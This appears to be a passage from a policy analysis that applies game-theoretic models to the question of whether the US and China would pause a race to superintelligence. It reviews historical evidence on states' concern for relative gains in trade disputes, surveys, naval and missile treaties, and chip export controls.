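The frontrunner may be hard to bring into an agreement. If it has an 80 percent chance of winning without one, it expects 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8, or 1.08, from racing, so it refuses a deal worth 1. Aarne and Petrie point out that the laggard could offer concessions. In this case they would need to be worth only 8 percent of the value of cooperation, which seems feasible if the two sides can find something to trade.

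They also admit that treating defeat and catastrophe as equally bad is unrealistic, because states would probably rather be conquered by people than destroyed by AI. If defeat is worth 0.5 instead of 0, a state cheats once its chance of winning passes 61 percent. A state that finds defeat more tolerable has more reason to gamble on a race. The fear of losing therefore helps sustain this agreement, because a cheater would start a race it might lose.

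### At what point would a state pause?

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) calculate how bad loss of control would have to be for a state to stop racing to superintelligence. Winning safely is worth 1 and losing safely is worth 1 − W, where W is now the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1, rather than the rival's payoff. Losing control harms both states by an amount C, measured relative to the value of winning. If C is 3, losing control is three times as bad as winning is good.

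Each state either races or pauses. A racing state that wins has a 15 percent chance of losing control of its AI. Pausing removes this risk if the state wins, but slows it down. How much the lost speed matters depends on σ, which Roussel and colleagues call technological uncertainty. When σ is low, a small advantage in speed or capability almost decides the race.

Take two evenly matched states, with W at 1 and σ at 0.1. If both pause, each has an even chance of winning and expects 0.5. If one of them races while the other pauses, its chance of winning rises to 82 percent. Its expected payoff is then

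0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C), or about 0.695 − 0.123C.

This falls below 0.5 once C passes 1.59, so beyond that point a state would rather match its rival's pause than exploit it.

A state must fear catastrophe much more, with C at 8.86 or more, to pause while its rival races. Pausing cuts its chance of a safe win from 42.5 percent to 18 percent, but lowers the risk of catastrophe only from 15 percent to 12 percent, because the rival will probably win and build the dangerous system anyway. Unilateral restraint is therefore a very poor choice for a state with an equal rival, even if it takes the danger seriously.

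For any winner's advantage W, evenly matched states will pause if their rival does when C is at least 2.59W − 1, and will pause alone when C is at least 9.86W − 1. With W at 0.7, these thresholds drop to 0.81 and 5.91. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that losing is much less terrible if the loser can catch up later, which here would mean a W well below 1. The thresholds also fall if speed matters less. Doubling σ to 0.2 while keeping W at 1 lowers them to 0.76 and 2.16.

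Roussel and colleagues distinguish four outcomes. In "Preemption", both states race, even if they expect it to end badly. In "Trust", each state pauses if it expects the other to pause, and otherwise races. In "Safe Harmony", both pause whatever the other does. Two equal states with W at 1 and σ at 0.1 move from Preemption to Trust when C reaches 1.59, and to Safe Harmony when it reaches 8.86. In "Subversion", which requires a large gap between the states, the frontrunner is safe enough to pause and the laggard races to overtake it.

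The next table shows why the two sides respond so differently. It gives the lowest C at which a state pauses, for different chances of winning if both go at the same pace, again with W at 1 and σ at 0.1.

| State's chance of winning | C needed to match a pause | C needed to pause alone |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 3.66 | 16.76 |
| 25 percent | 2.88 | 13.80 |
| 50 percent | 1.59 | 8.86 |
| 75 percent | 0.29 | 3.93 |
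| 90 percent | any | 0.97 |

A frontrunner with a 90 percent chance of winning raises that chance to only 98 percent by racing while its rival pauses, and it accepts a risk of catastrophe of almost 15 percent. A laggard with a 10 percent chance more than triples it, to 33 percent, and adds only 5 percent to the risk of catastrophe, since its unsafe system does harm only if the laggard wins. The laggard therefore needs to fear catastrophe more than the frontrunner does before it will stop racing.

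Roussel and colleagues write that the temptation to cut corners is strongest when the two states are level. Their formulas support this only for the leading state. A mutual pause needs both states, and the trailing state is harder to persuade, so the C needed for a stable pause is lowest at parity and rises as the gap widens. If so, a country that builds a large lead to secure a pause may make its rival less willing to join.

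W gives each state a reason to win, but no reason to value its rival's loss in itself. Giving both states a relative-gains weight of 0.8 raises the threshold for matching a pause from 1.59 to 3.66 if they take no consolation in each other's ruin, and to 18.3 if they do.

The model covers a single decision, so neither state can punish cheating later or change its mind as the technology develops. Both states also agree on the size of the danger. The model's "pause" differs from what most people mean by a moratorium, because both states keep working at maximum safety and one of them still reaches superintelligence first. With W at 1, a mutual pause between equals therefore leaves each with a 50 percent chance of total defeat.

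A pause that really stopped the contest would probably be worth more. If each state valued it at two thirds of a safe win, the ratio Aarne and Petrie use for cooperation, the C needed to match a pause would fall from 1.59 to 0.23. The states would also need to believe that the pause would last, or that they could agree on how to end it.

### The argument that the race is a trust problem

States in the "Trust" outcome don't want to cheat a rival that is holding back, but they have to believe that the rival is holding back. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the race to superintelligence is this kind of "trust dilemma", another name for Jervis's Stag Hunt.

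Katzke and Futerman begin with two assumptions that they attribute to people who want the United States to race. The first is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. The second is that states are rational, well informed and put their own survival first. Katzke and Futerman don't defend these assumptions, but argue that anyone who accepts them should also expect a race to be extremely dangerous.

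One danger to both sides is war. If superintelligence could defeat a nuclear deterrent, a rival would see the project as a threat to its existence and might attack the data centres before it was finished. The leading state could avoid an attack if its rival hadn't noticed what superintelligence would mean, but then the leader would have no reason to race. It could try to hide the project, but the project's size would make that hard. The rival might also hold back because it thought it could win the race, but then the race would be so close that the leader would have no time to spare for safety.

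The assumptions that motivate a race also make loss of control more likely. A state could gain a decisive advantage only if AI improved so fast that rivals had no time to respond. Its own researchers would have equally little time to learn to control each new system. Even if they succeeded, the few people in charge of the system would have the same overwhelming advantage over their fellow citizens. Katzke and Futerman think a successful American project would probably undermine the democracy it was meant to protect.

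Katzke and Futerman conclude from this that each state would rather hold back if it expected the other to do the same. That conclusion is less secure than they suggest, because two states in a prisoner's dilemma also prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race, yet each cheats for the chance to race alone. Suppose cooperation is worth 1 to a state, winning the race is worth 1.5, and falling to any of the three dangers is worth 0. If a lone racer has an 80 percent chance of avoiding each danger, it avoids all three 51 percent of the time. Racing is then worth 0.77, and the state does better to cooperate. If the chance is 90 percent each time, racing is worth 1.09 and the state cheats. Whether the dangers are enough to prevent cheating therefore depends on how likely they are, though Katzke and Futerman write as though any non-negligible chance would be enough.

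*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, gives a simpler threshold. In its model, a state that builds superintelligence either wins or causes a catastrophe, and nothing changes if neither state builds it. A state would rather hold back alongside its rival if the chance of catastrophe is above 50 percent when catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, above 10 percent when it is nine times as bad, and above 1 percent when it is 99 times as bad. The threshold doesn't depend on how bad losing would be, because a state can't lose to a rival that isn't building superintelligence.

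Fear of losing still affects how much a state must trust its rival before it will hold back. Suppose catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good and has a 20 percent chance of happening. If defeat is as bad as winning is good, a state holds back when it thinks there is at least a 44 percent chance that its rival will too. If defeat is five times as bad, that threshold rises to 71 percent.

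A state needs less confidence in its rival's restraint to hold back itself when racing alone is less attractive. Katzke and Futerman illustrate the dilemma with payoffs of 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for mutual racing and 0 for restraint alone. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees even an 11 percent chance that its rival will. The required confidence is higher in Roussel and colleagues' model. For two equal states with W at 1 and σ at 0.1, it is 79 percent when C is 2, 48 percent when C is 3, and 20 percent when C is 5.

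Katzke and Futerman therefore think that inspections could be far from perfect and still support an agreement. They doubt that states could limit AI in general, because its military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart. But they argue that a superintelligence project would be easier to recognise, because it would need enormous data centres that satellites could see. They acknowledge that this could change if developers learned to spread training across many sites or needed much less computing power. Satellites also can't show whether the next model trained in a data centre will exceed an agreed limit on capabilities.

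*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic. It identifies a "suicide region" in which states race even though they expect racing to leave them worse off, because coming second would be worse. Suppose deploying AGI first is worth −1 and coming second is worth −3. A state that expects its rival to go ahead will try to get there first, so both end up in a race neither wanted. The paper concludes that voluntary pauses are unlikely to work because they don't change the payoffs.

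In this example, though, a mutual pause worth 0 would be stable, because neither state would give up 0 for −1. The pause could hold with the same payoffs, but each state would have to come to expect the other to pause. An unverified promise would do little to create that expectation, so the paper's doubts about voluntary pauses are reasonable even if its explanation is incomplete.

### What if leaders doubt the danger, or think defeat is just as bad?

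The thresholds above depend on what leaders believe, and leaders may think the danger is small. In Roussel and colleagues' model, racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. If a government thinks the risk is only 5 percent but expects the same gain in speed from racing, the C at which it would match an equal rival's pause rises from 1.59 to 6.77. At 1 percent, it rises to about 38. A government might still pause at 1 percent if it has human extinction in mind and thinks that would be hundreds of times as bad as winning would be good, but it would not if it imagines a serious, recoverable accident.

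An agreement also needs both governments to be worried. Suppose one puts C at 5 and the other at 1. The second will race whatever the first does. The first knows this and will race too, because 5 is far below the 8.86 it would take to pause alone, so the less worried government decides the outcome. Rendall and colleagues describe a similar problem, the unilateralist's curse, in which the least cautious of several actors determines what happens to them all. Abraham and colleagues stress that countries need common knowledge of the risks, so that each knows the other is worried too.

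Another objection is that loss of control would be terrible, but defeat would be no better. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning from Hendrycks and colleagues that officials who couldn't tolerate falling behind a rival might accept a double-digit risk of losing control. They compare this to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". Arthur Compton, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, took the opposite view when considering whether the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere. Katzke and Futerman quote him as saying that it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity.

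Katzke and Futerman give an example of reasoning that leads to a race. In it, the United States is close to building superintelligence and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States doesn't, and it considers a Chinese victory as bad as loss of control. It therefore builds, because loss of control is the less likely of the two. By the same reasoning, it would hold back if an agreement could bring the chance of China building superintelligence below 10 percent. So even a government that considers the two outcomes equally bad has a reason to want an agreement that works.

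The type of agreement matters a lot to such a government. In Roussel and colleagues' model with W at 1, a state that ranks defeat and catastrophe equally has a C of 0, so it always races. In Aarne and Petrie's model, a state with the same ranking supports an agreement unless the cheater's chance of winning is above 74 percent. The results differ because Aarne and Petrie's agreement preserves the balance of power, while a pause in Roussel and colleagues' model leaves each state with an even chance of defeat. Leaders who dread defeat may therefore reject a promise to race more safely but accept a verified halt.

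Leaders may also weigh the outcomes differently than their countries would. The concentration of power that Katzke and Futerman fear would be a disaster for most citizens, but perhaps not for those holding it. One commenter on the LessWrong post adds that a leader might hope superintelligence would cure ageing in time to save them. Roussel and colleagues note that an American administration faces an election every four years, which can reward choices that hurt the country in the long run.

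Some people treat the danger as a reason to race. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a healthy American lead would leave time to slow down at the critical moment and do extra safety work. Roussel and colleagues' figures partly support this, since a frontrunner with a 90 percent chance of winning would pause alone once C reached 0.97, though its rival would keep racing until C reached 3.66. Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner's plan also requires that China not attack while the United States is getting ahead, and that the American government use its lead for safety.

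### How officials talk about losing control

Roussel and colleagues believe that governments' estimate of C is rising. They cite the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, in which 28 countries, including the United States and China, raised concerns about catastrophic risks from frontier AI. They also cite President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI safety and the AI safety institutes that Britain, the United States and others set up.

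Most of this evidence comes from 2023 and 2024, and much of the American part comes from an administration that has since left office. Rendall and colleagues report that the Trump administration has said it intends to achieve "global AI dominance" but has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be properly aligned. In early 2025, its push to dismiss recently hired federal employees threatened most of the government's AI staff, including those working on safety. Two of Roussel's co-authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence until it is safe. This is a reason for caution about their reading of the political trend, though it doesn't affect their mathematics.

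In September 2026, when calls to slow AI down were in the news, Trump declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and said that the United States led China and would continue to. According to the New York Times story that Rendall and colleagues cite for these remarks, he also said that a smart president is all it takes to rein in AI. In the models' terms, these remarks amount to a high W and a low chance of catastrophe, the combination least favourable to a pause.

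Chinese officials have spoken about the danger more directly. According to the LessWrong post, Xi Jinping mentioned the risk of "loss of control" in a recent speech, though its author warns that outsiders find this hard to interpret. Rendall and colleagues see little sign, at least in public, that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that American actors, many of them in the technology industry, have almost entirely constructed the story that China is racing. However, in 2025 Eddie Wu, chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba, announced a roadmap towards superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment.

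Speeches are weak evidence of what either government would accept. The state that is behind has a reason to exaggerate the danger if that might slow the leader down, while the leader has a reason to understate it. Xi's remark would be stronger evidence if China gave up something valuable to reduce the risk.

If China has no plan to build AGI quickly, one of the main arguments for an American race disappears because, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out, there is no urgent need to race against it. But Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to start racing if the idea of a race takes hold. In a trust dilemma, expecting a race is enough to produce one, even though both governments would have preferred to hold back.

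## Have states given up their own gains to hold back a rival?

Long before people worried about an AI race, scholars searched trade disputes, opinion surveys and arms treaties for signs that governments or voters would turn down a deal that would benefit them to keep a rival from getting ahead. Refusals are hard to interpret because a government that rejects a deal because its rival would gain more acts the same way as one that is protecting an industry, pleasing voters or holding out for better terms.

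Refusals are hard to interpret, though. A government that rejects a deal because its rival would gain more behaves just like one that is protecting an industry, pleasing voters or holding out for better terms.

### Trade between allies

In the best-known study, *Cooperation among Nations*, Grieco (1990) tested his own theory against the Tokyo Round, a set of world trade talks that ended in 1979. The talks produced several codes on non-tariff barriers, which are obstacles to trade other than import taxes, such as technical standards that foreign products can't easily meet or government contracts only local companies can win. Grieco followed the codes from 1980 to 1987 to see whether governments complied, how they settled disputes and whether they could agree on further rules.

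Some codes worked better than others. Cheating doesn't explain the difference well, because mostly the same governments dealt with each other year after year under all of them. Grieco argues that the European Community resisted stronger rules on government purchasing and technical standards partly because it expected the United States to gain more from them. The codes survived but achieved less than they could have.

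The test was hard for realism because the Americans and Europeans were allies. But the Community might have refused even if it cared only about absolute gains. If opening telephone contracts to American bidders would have ruined a European manufacturer, for example, the Community could have expected to lose outright. To show a relative-gains motive, a study has to establish that a government refused a deal from which it expected to benefit overall.

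It is also hard to establish what "the Community" wanted. Milner (1992) reviewed Grieco's book in *International Theories of Cooperation Among Nations* and argued that the focus of cooperation research on the international system is both a strength and a weakness. A study that treats each government as a single actor can easily miss the companies and ministries that pushed for a refusal.

Michael Mastanduno's *Do Relative Gains Matter?* (1991) examines decision-making within the American government during three disputes with Japan in the late 1980s. The first was over the FSX, a fighter aircraft that Japan planned to develop from the American F-16. Critics in Washington feared that Japan would use the technology to build up its aircraft industry. In 1989 the Bush administration reopened the agreement, won American companies about 40 percent of the production work, restricted access to some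 flight-control software, and then went ahead with the project.

In the second dispute, the United States pressed Japan to let foreign companies compete for government satellite contracts, and Japan agreed in 1990. In the third, American electronics companies wanted public money to catch up with Japan in high-definition television, and the administration refused.

Mastanduno found "clear signs of relative gains-seeking behavior" in the American policy process (quoted in Yeung and Quek, *Relative Gains in the Shadow of a Trade War*). These concerns had less effect on the policies themselves. The fighter case was the only one in which the United States risked a deal it expected to gain from, and it ended up changing the terms. Absolute gains explain the satellite dispute just as well, because American companies stood to sell more satellites. In television, the administration's dislike of subsidizing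 particular industries outweighed worry about Japan.

Companies also had their own reasons to describe Japan as a threat. Latham (1996), in *Market Opening or Corporate Welfare?*, argues that trade disputes with Japan often arose because American companies had neglected the Japanese market and then asked their government to make up for it. Latham wrote for the Cato Institute, a think tank that favors free trade, and examined only three cases. The argument is still plausible, because a company seeking help will persuade officials more easily by talking about national decline than about its profits. Officials may then repeat the company's language, so the concern about relative gains in government records may partly reflect corporate lobbying.

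### Trade with a possible enemy

If conversion is what worries states, they should be most careful about trading with countries they might fight. Joanne Gowa and Edward Mansfield tested this in *Power Politics and International Trade* (1993), using trade between major powers over the 80 years from 1905. They reasoned that trade makes both partners richer and so frees resources for their armed forces, which is welcome in an ally but dangerous in an adversary.

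Allies traded substantially more with each other. The effect was stronger when two great powers dominated world politics, as in the Cold War, than when several did. Rivalry over AI more closely resembles the two-power case.

The pattern has other explanations, however. Countries often ally with neighbours or with countries that have similar political systems, and they would probably trade more with these countries even without an alliance. During the Cold War, the Soviet bloc's planned economies did much of their trade with each other. Gowa and Mansfield's statistics show who traded with whom, but they can't show whether any government gave up a profitable exchange because its adversary would have gained more.

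Liberman (1996) argues in *Trading with the Enemy* that earlier research exaggerated the importance of relative gains by confusing policies meant to make a country safer with policies meant to make it richer. He studied two pairs of states that later fought each other, Britain and Germany before the First World War and the United States and Japan before the Second. He concludes that relative economic gains were not very important in either case.

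Liberman attributes this to the presence of several great powers in both periods. When alliances can shift, a state can't be confident that cutting trade with one rival will make it safer, and economic conflict may make that rival more hostile. His conclusion is compatible with Gowa and Mansfield's because they also found a weaker effect when there were several powers.

The United States gave up a profitable trade with Japan once Japan's gains from it had an obvious and immediate military use. It had sold Japan oil and scrap metal for years while Japan was fighting in China, but it banned scrap exports in 1940 and cut off oil in 1941. By then Japan was moving into Southeast Asia, and the fuel was going directly into its war effort.

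Some states even trade with an enemy after a war has begun. *Sleeping with the Enemy* compared trade within seven pairs of states before, during and after wars since 1870. In most cases war had no significant effect on trade, although it sometimes caused a temporary fall. Seven pairs is a small sample, and figures for total trade don't show whether a country was selling its enemy food or explosives.

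*Trade in War* suggests that whether a government allows or bans trade in a good with its enemy depends on how soon the enemy can turn its gains into military strength and how much revenue the state would lose by stopping the trade.

| | Stopping the trade would cost much revenue | Stopping the trade would cost little revenue |
|---|---|---|
| **Enemy can convert the gain quickly** | Trade continues | Trade stops |
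| **Enemy can convert the gain only slowly** | Trade continues | Trade continues |

If an enemy needs five years to turn its gains from trade into military power, those gains won't help it in a two-year war. Even when the enemy can convert its gains quickly, a state may keep trading if it needs the revenue for its own long-term security. On this account, a state gives up its own gains only when the enemy would benefit soon and the sacrifice is small.

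The clearest case of a long sacrifice in peacetime is the Western limits on exports to the Soviet bloc during the Cold War. From 1950 the United States and its allies coordinated these limits through a committee called CoCom. They concentrated on goods with military uses, and their companies lost sales as a result. The allies disagreed about how much to give up. West European governments wanted more trade with the East and pressed for a shorter list of restricted goods, which they got in 1954.

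### Would voters reject a lopsided deal?

A survey experiment can come close to repeating a negotiation with only the rival's share changed, which history never does. Rousseau (2002), in *Motivations for Choice*, asked students at four American universities and, separately, members of the public in Virginia about a trade agreement that would bring small gains to the United States and major gains to a partner (Russia, China, Japan or Canada). Anyone who opposed the agreement was turning down an American gain. Yeung and Quek report that respondents were more likely to support the deal with Russia or Canada than with China or Japan.

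Everyone saw the same uneven division, so the experiment shows that the partner's identity mattered, but not how much the gap itself mattered. The ranking is odd if people were thinking about war, because Japan was an American ally and Russia had thousands of nuclear weapons. Respondents may have seen Japan and China as economic competitors, which would fit Rousseau's conclusion that concern for relative gains varies with a person's beliefs, the opponent and the situation.

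An experiment by Richard Herrmann, Philip Tetlock and Matthew Diascro (2001) varied both the partner and how the gains were divided. They presented Americans with twelve scenarios in which the partner was an ally or an enemy, and rich or poor. According to Yeung and Quek, support for restricting trade was highest when the United States fell behind a rich enemy. The conversion argument predicts this, because a rich enemy has both the means and the motive to use its gains against the United States.

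In *The Impact of In-group Favoritism on Trade Preferences*, Mutz and Kim (2017) described a trade policy to a national sample of 2,350 people in December 2013, keeping the American gain constant. One group read that the policy would create jobs in both the United States and the partner country. Another read that it would create jobs in the United States while the partner lost jobs. Average support on a four-point scale was almost identical, 2.78 in one group and 2.74 in the other.

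The averages combined two opposite reactions. Mutz and Kim had measured social dominance orientation, which is how much a person prefers hierarchy to equality between groups. People who scored below the median liked the policy more when both countries gained, and those above it liked the policy more when the partner lost. Two months earlier, about half of the sample had said that trade helped employment in the partner country and hurt it in the United States. People with this zero-sum view of trade also preferred the policy that hurt the partner.

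Even these people may not have been thinking only about the gap. Mutz and Kim checked how respondents had understood the policy and found that people thought the United States gained more when the partner lost jobs, although the stated American gain was the same. Some may therefore have chosen what looked to them like a larger absolute gain. They also gave up nothing by preferring that the partner lose, so the experiment can't show that they would have given something up to hold the other country back.

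A third group read that Americans would lose jobs while the partner gained them. When one American would lose a job and 1,000 people abroad would gain one, only 22 percent favored the policy. A respondent who gave no weight to foreigners would also oppose losing an American job, so this result isn't strong evidence of rivalry. *How Much Is One American Worth?*, which reports survey experiments on representative samples of Americans and Canadians, similarly examines how much weight people give to foreigners' livelihoods and whether seeing trade as a competition lowers that weight.

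Yeung and Quek designed their experiment to isolate the effect of relative gains. In August 2018, during the US-China trade war, they asked 1,733 Americans about changes to import limits. Half considered removing limits, which would benefit both countries. The other half considered imposing them, which would benefit Americans and hurt the trading partner. In each half, some respondents also learned that the effect on the partner would be larger than the American gain. The table shows average support on a scale from 0 to 6.

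| Policy and partner | No comparison given | Partner's gain or loss is larger | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove limits, China | 4.4 | 3.7 | −0.7 |
| Remove limits, unnamed country | 4.9 | 4.6 | −0.3 |
| Impose limits, China | 3.4 | 2.8 | −0.6 |
| Impose limits, unnamed country | 3.4 | 2.6 | −0.8 |

Learning that China would gain more reduced the share who supported removing limits by 10.7 percentage points. For an unnamed country, the drop was 5.9 points, which could be due to chance. People seem to mind more when the partner is China, but the evidence for a difference is not strong. Based on Yeung and Quek's figures, a gap as large as the one between the drops of 0.7 and 0.3 would appear about one time in ten if people treated the two partners alike.

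Support for the lopsided deal with China was still 3.7, above the midpoint of 3, so the average respondent leaned towards accepting it despite disliking China's larger gain.

The results for imposing limits contradict the formula V − ψW. Larger Chinese losses made the policy less popular, whereas they should have made it more popular if people valued every unit their rival lost. Yeung and Quek attribute this to concern for the people who would be hurt, and respondents' written explanations support this reading. Respondents disliked falling behind China but had little wish to get further ahead at China's expense. This is closer to Grieco's description of defensive states than to his formula, in which a larger lead is a benefit.

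Yeung and Quek recruited their respondents through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Its users don't exactly match the American population, but the main results held when the sample was reweighted by age, gender, education and party. A more important limitation is that the questions concerned the welfare of citizens. An agreement about weapons might produce a stronger reaction to the gap, and voters have less say over such agreements.

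### A treaty about the ratio itself

In the Washington Naval Treaty of February 1922, five countries negotiated the relative sizes of their navies. The treaty allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons each of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers). Japan got 315,000 tons, which gave the three countries a ratio of 5:5:3. France and Italy got 175,000 tons each.

Japan had asked for 70 percent of the American tonnage and settled for 60. The difference mattered because Japanese naval planners believed that a fleet crossing the Pacific to attack would need to be at least 50 percent stronger than the defender. The American fleet would be 43 percent stronger than Japan's under the 70 percent ratio, which was below that threshold, but 67 percent stronger under the 60 percent ratio.

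To make the lower ratio acceptable, the three countries agreed not to build new bases or fortifications on many of their Pacific islands, including the American-held Philippines and Guam. The United States kept its advantage in ships, but without strong bases nearby, its fleet would lose some of its strength on the way to Japan. If it lost a tenth, the effective ratio would fall from 5:3 to 4.5:3, the 50 percent margin that Japanese planners thought an attacker needed.

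Without a treaty, Japan would probably have ended up with much less than 60 percent, because the United States had a far larger economy and was already building a huge fleet. Japan could therefore care a great deal about the gap and still accept a permanent disadvantage. American negotiators knew that Japan would settle, because codebreakers were reading its diplomatic telegrams.

The American decision is harder to explain as a pursuit of relative gains. The United States could have outbuilt everyone, but it accepted equality with Britain, let Japan have more than half the American tonnage and scrapped ships already under construction. It gave up a larger lead to save money and avoid an arms race.

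The treaty didn't limit the number of cruisers, which are smaller warships, and countries soon began competing to build them. At Geneva in 1927, the United States, Britain and Japan tried to extend the limits but failed, mainly because the Americans and British couldn't agree. The United States wanted equal total tonnage and large ships that could cross the Pacific, while Britain wanted many smaller ships to protect its trade routes. Neither seriously expected to fight the other, so the failure suggests that states can worry about the gap even when they don't see a rival as dangerous. But Britain also had a separate reason to refuse, because it believed it needed more cruisers whatever the Americans built. The two countries reached a compromise in London three years later.

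The 5:3 ratio with Japan lasted until the end of 1936. In 1934 a more militaristic Japanese government gave notice that it would leave the treaty, and in January 1936 its delegates walked out of a conference when the other powers refused to grant them naval equality. Japan had accepted the ratio in 1922, but its leaders found it intolerable once they were planning for a conflict in which they expected to need a larger fleet.

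### Equal numbers of missiles

The United States and the Soviet Union were much more hostile to each other than the naval powers of 1922 had been, and they did not limit their long-range missiles until 1972. Their interim agreement froze the number of launchers for five years. It allowed the United States 1,054 on land and up to 710 on submarines, and the Soviet Union about 1,600 on land and up to 950 on submarines.

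The Soviet advantage was smaller than it looked because the agreement left out bombers, in which the United States was ahead, and the number of warheads each missile carried. Senator Henry Jackson, a Democrat, still objected to the unequal totals. His amendment urged the president to seek a later treaty that would not limit the United States to lower levels of intercontinental forces than the Soviet Union. The Senate adopted the amendment 56 to 35 in September 1972, then approved the interim agreement 88 to 2.

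So the Senate accepted a gap only if it was temporary. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to the same ceiling, 2,400 missile launchers and bombers each, and the SALT II treaty of 1979 also set equal ceilings. The United States never ratified SALT II, in part because the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, but both sides largely observed its limits for several years.

The equal ceiling of 2,400 was above the number of launchers and bombers that the United States then had, so it left room for an American build-up. A lower but unequal limit might have reduced the number of weapons more. Two states that insist on equal numbers may both end up with more weapons than either needs.

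The Senate's concern is surprising on Powell's account, because both countries could already destroy each other and a few hundred extra launchers should have added little usable power. But Jackson and other critics feared that the Soviet Union might one day destroy most American land-based missiles in a first strike, which would make numbers matter again. Jackson had also just run for president, and he represented Washington State, where Boeing, which built American missiles and bombers, was a major employer. Voters could understand a comparison of totals much more easily than an argument about which forces would survive an attack.

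The agreement was easier to keep because both sides could count each other's launchers by satellite. Fearon cites leaving a rival's spy satellites alone as an example of cooperation that an unspoken threat could sustain, since a state that shot down its rival's satellites could expect to lose its own.

### How often did the gap decide the outcome?

Concern about relative gains helped to block an arms control agreement in 1927 and to end one in 1936. Much more often it changed the terms, as with the fighter aircraft, the Pacific bases and the equal missile ceilings. Outright refusal seems to have been uncommon, but this record probably understates it, because governments rarely propose deals they know the other side will reject, and deals that are never proposed leave little for historians to study.

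The long wait for a limit on missiles could be an example. The limit came in 1972, about 25 years into the Cold War, and each side's fear of the other's gains may have kept them from considering earlier proposals. Another explanation for the early arms competition is Fearon's point that patient states hold out for better terms.

States seem to have responded more to how directly a rival could use a particular gain than to the overall military stakes. Higher stakes alone don't explain why friendly navies failed to agree in 1927 while nuclear-armed enemies succeeded in 1972. The United States kept selling oil to Japan until the fuel was supporting an immediate military advance, and CoCom concentrated on goods with military uses. Japan accepted a smaller fleet when the treaty also made the American fleet harder to use against it. This fits Powell's account better than a general dislike of being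 behind, although the behaviour of allies over trade supports Grieco and is hard to explain with Powell's model.

Whether domestic companies gained or lost from a policy helps show whether lobbying or fear of a rival drove it. When the United States demanded more of the work on Japan's fighter, American companies benefited, so their influence could explain the demand. Under CoCom's limits, Western exporters lost sales, and few other companies gained any protection because Soviet goods hardly competed with theirs. Industry had more reason to oppose the limits than to support them, so lobbying is a weak explanation for them.

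## Do chip export controls show a state paying to keep its lead?

In a speech in September 2022, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, abandoned a long-standing aim of American export policy, which was to stay "only a couple of generations ahead" of competitors in certain key technologies. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), he says the country must instead keep "as large of a lead as possible" in foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips.

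Under the old aim, the United States could safely sell China anything that left China two generations behind, but under Sullivan's aim, any sale that helps China catch up does some harm, however far behind China is. Sullivan's aim therefore fits Grieco's formula better than it fits Grieco's description of states as defensive.

This doesn't prove that American officials had started to care more about each unit China gained. In a later *Foreign Affairs* essay, Sullivan writes that American policy had for decades treated China as an imitator a few steps behind and assumed the lead would last. Once officials doubted that it would, they might have wanted a wider safety margin even if their relative-gains weight (ψ) had stayed the same.

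Export controls are better evidence than a speech, because they cost American companies sales.

### How the rules changed

Three weeks after Sullivan's speech, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Its announcement, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), gives mostly military reasons, such as China's use of these chips to develop weapons of mass destruction and speed up military decisions, but also mentions human rights abuses. The rules on advanced chips covered every buyer in China, not just the armed forces and their suppliers. *US Imposes Additional Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing* (2022), by the law firm Covington, describes the rules as a new policy of "technology containment" that the speech had previewed.

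Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, responded by selling China slower versions of its chips that stayed just within the limits. The bureau closed this and other loopholes a year later. *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, summarises the changes. Nvidia then designed a weaker chip for China, the H20.

| Date | Change | Direction |
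|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for advanced chips and chipmaking equipment going to China | Tighter |
| October 2023 | Limits extended to the slower chips made for China | Tighter |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system | Tighter, but never enforced |
| April 2025 | Licence needed for the H20 | Tighter |
| July–August 2025 | H20 sales allowed for 15 percent of the revenue | Looser |
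| January 2026 | H200 sales considered case by case, with a 25 percent tariff | Looser |
| November 2026 | Limits on renting computing power to Chinese companies abroad | Tighter |

The AI Diffusion Rule was the most ambitious of these controls. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* says the rule would have limited the most advanced American models and large clusters of chips to buyers willing to accept security conditions. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), companies and allied governments had protested against the rule.

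### What did the controls cost?

In August 2022 Nvidia warned that new licence requirements put about $400 million of sales at risk in a single quarter. In May 2025, after the government restricted the H20, Nvidia reported a $4.5 billion charge for chips and orders it could no longer use and expected to lose another $8 billion of sales in the following quarter. Its competitor AMD warned of charges of up to $800 million. Equipment makers lost business too. Lam Research expected the 2022 rules to cost it $2–2.5 billion of sales in 2023.

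Nvidia's quarterly sales at risk rose about twentyfold in under three years, mainly because demand for AI chips surged. AI's growing value had made selling chips to China more dangerous, but had also raised the cost of blocking those sales.

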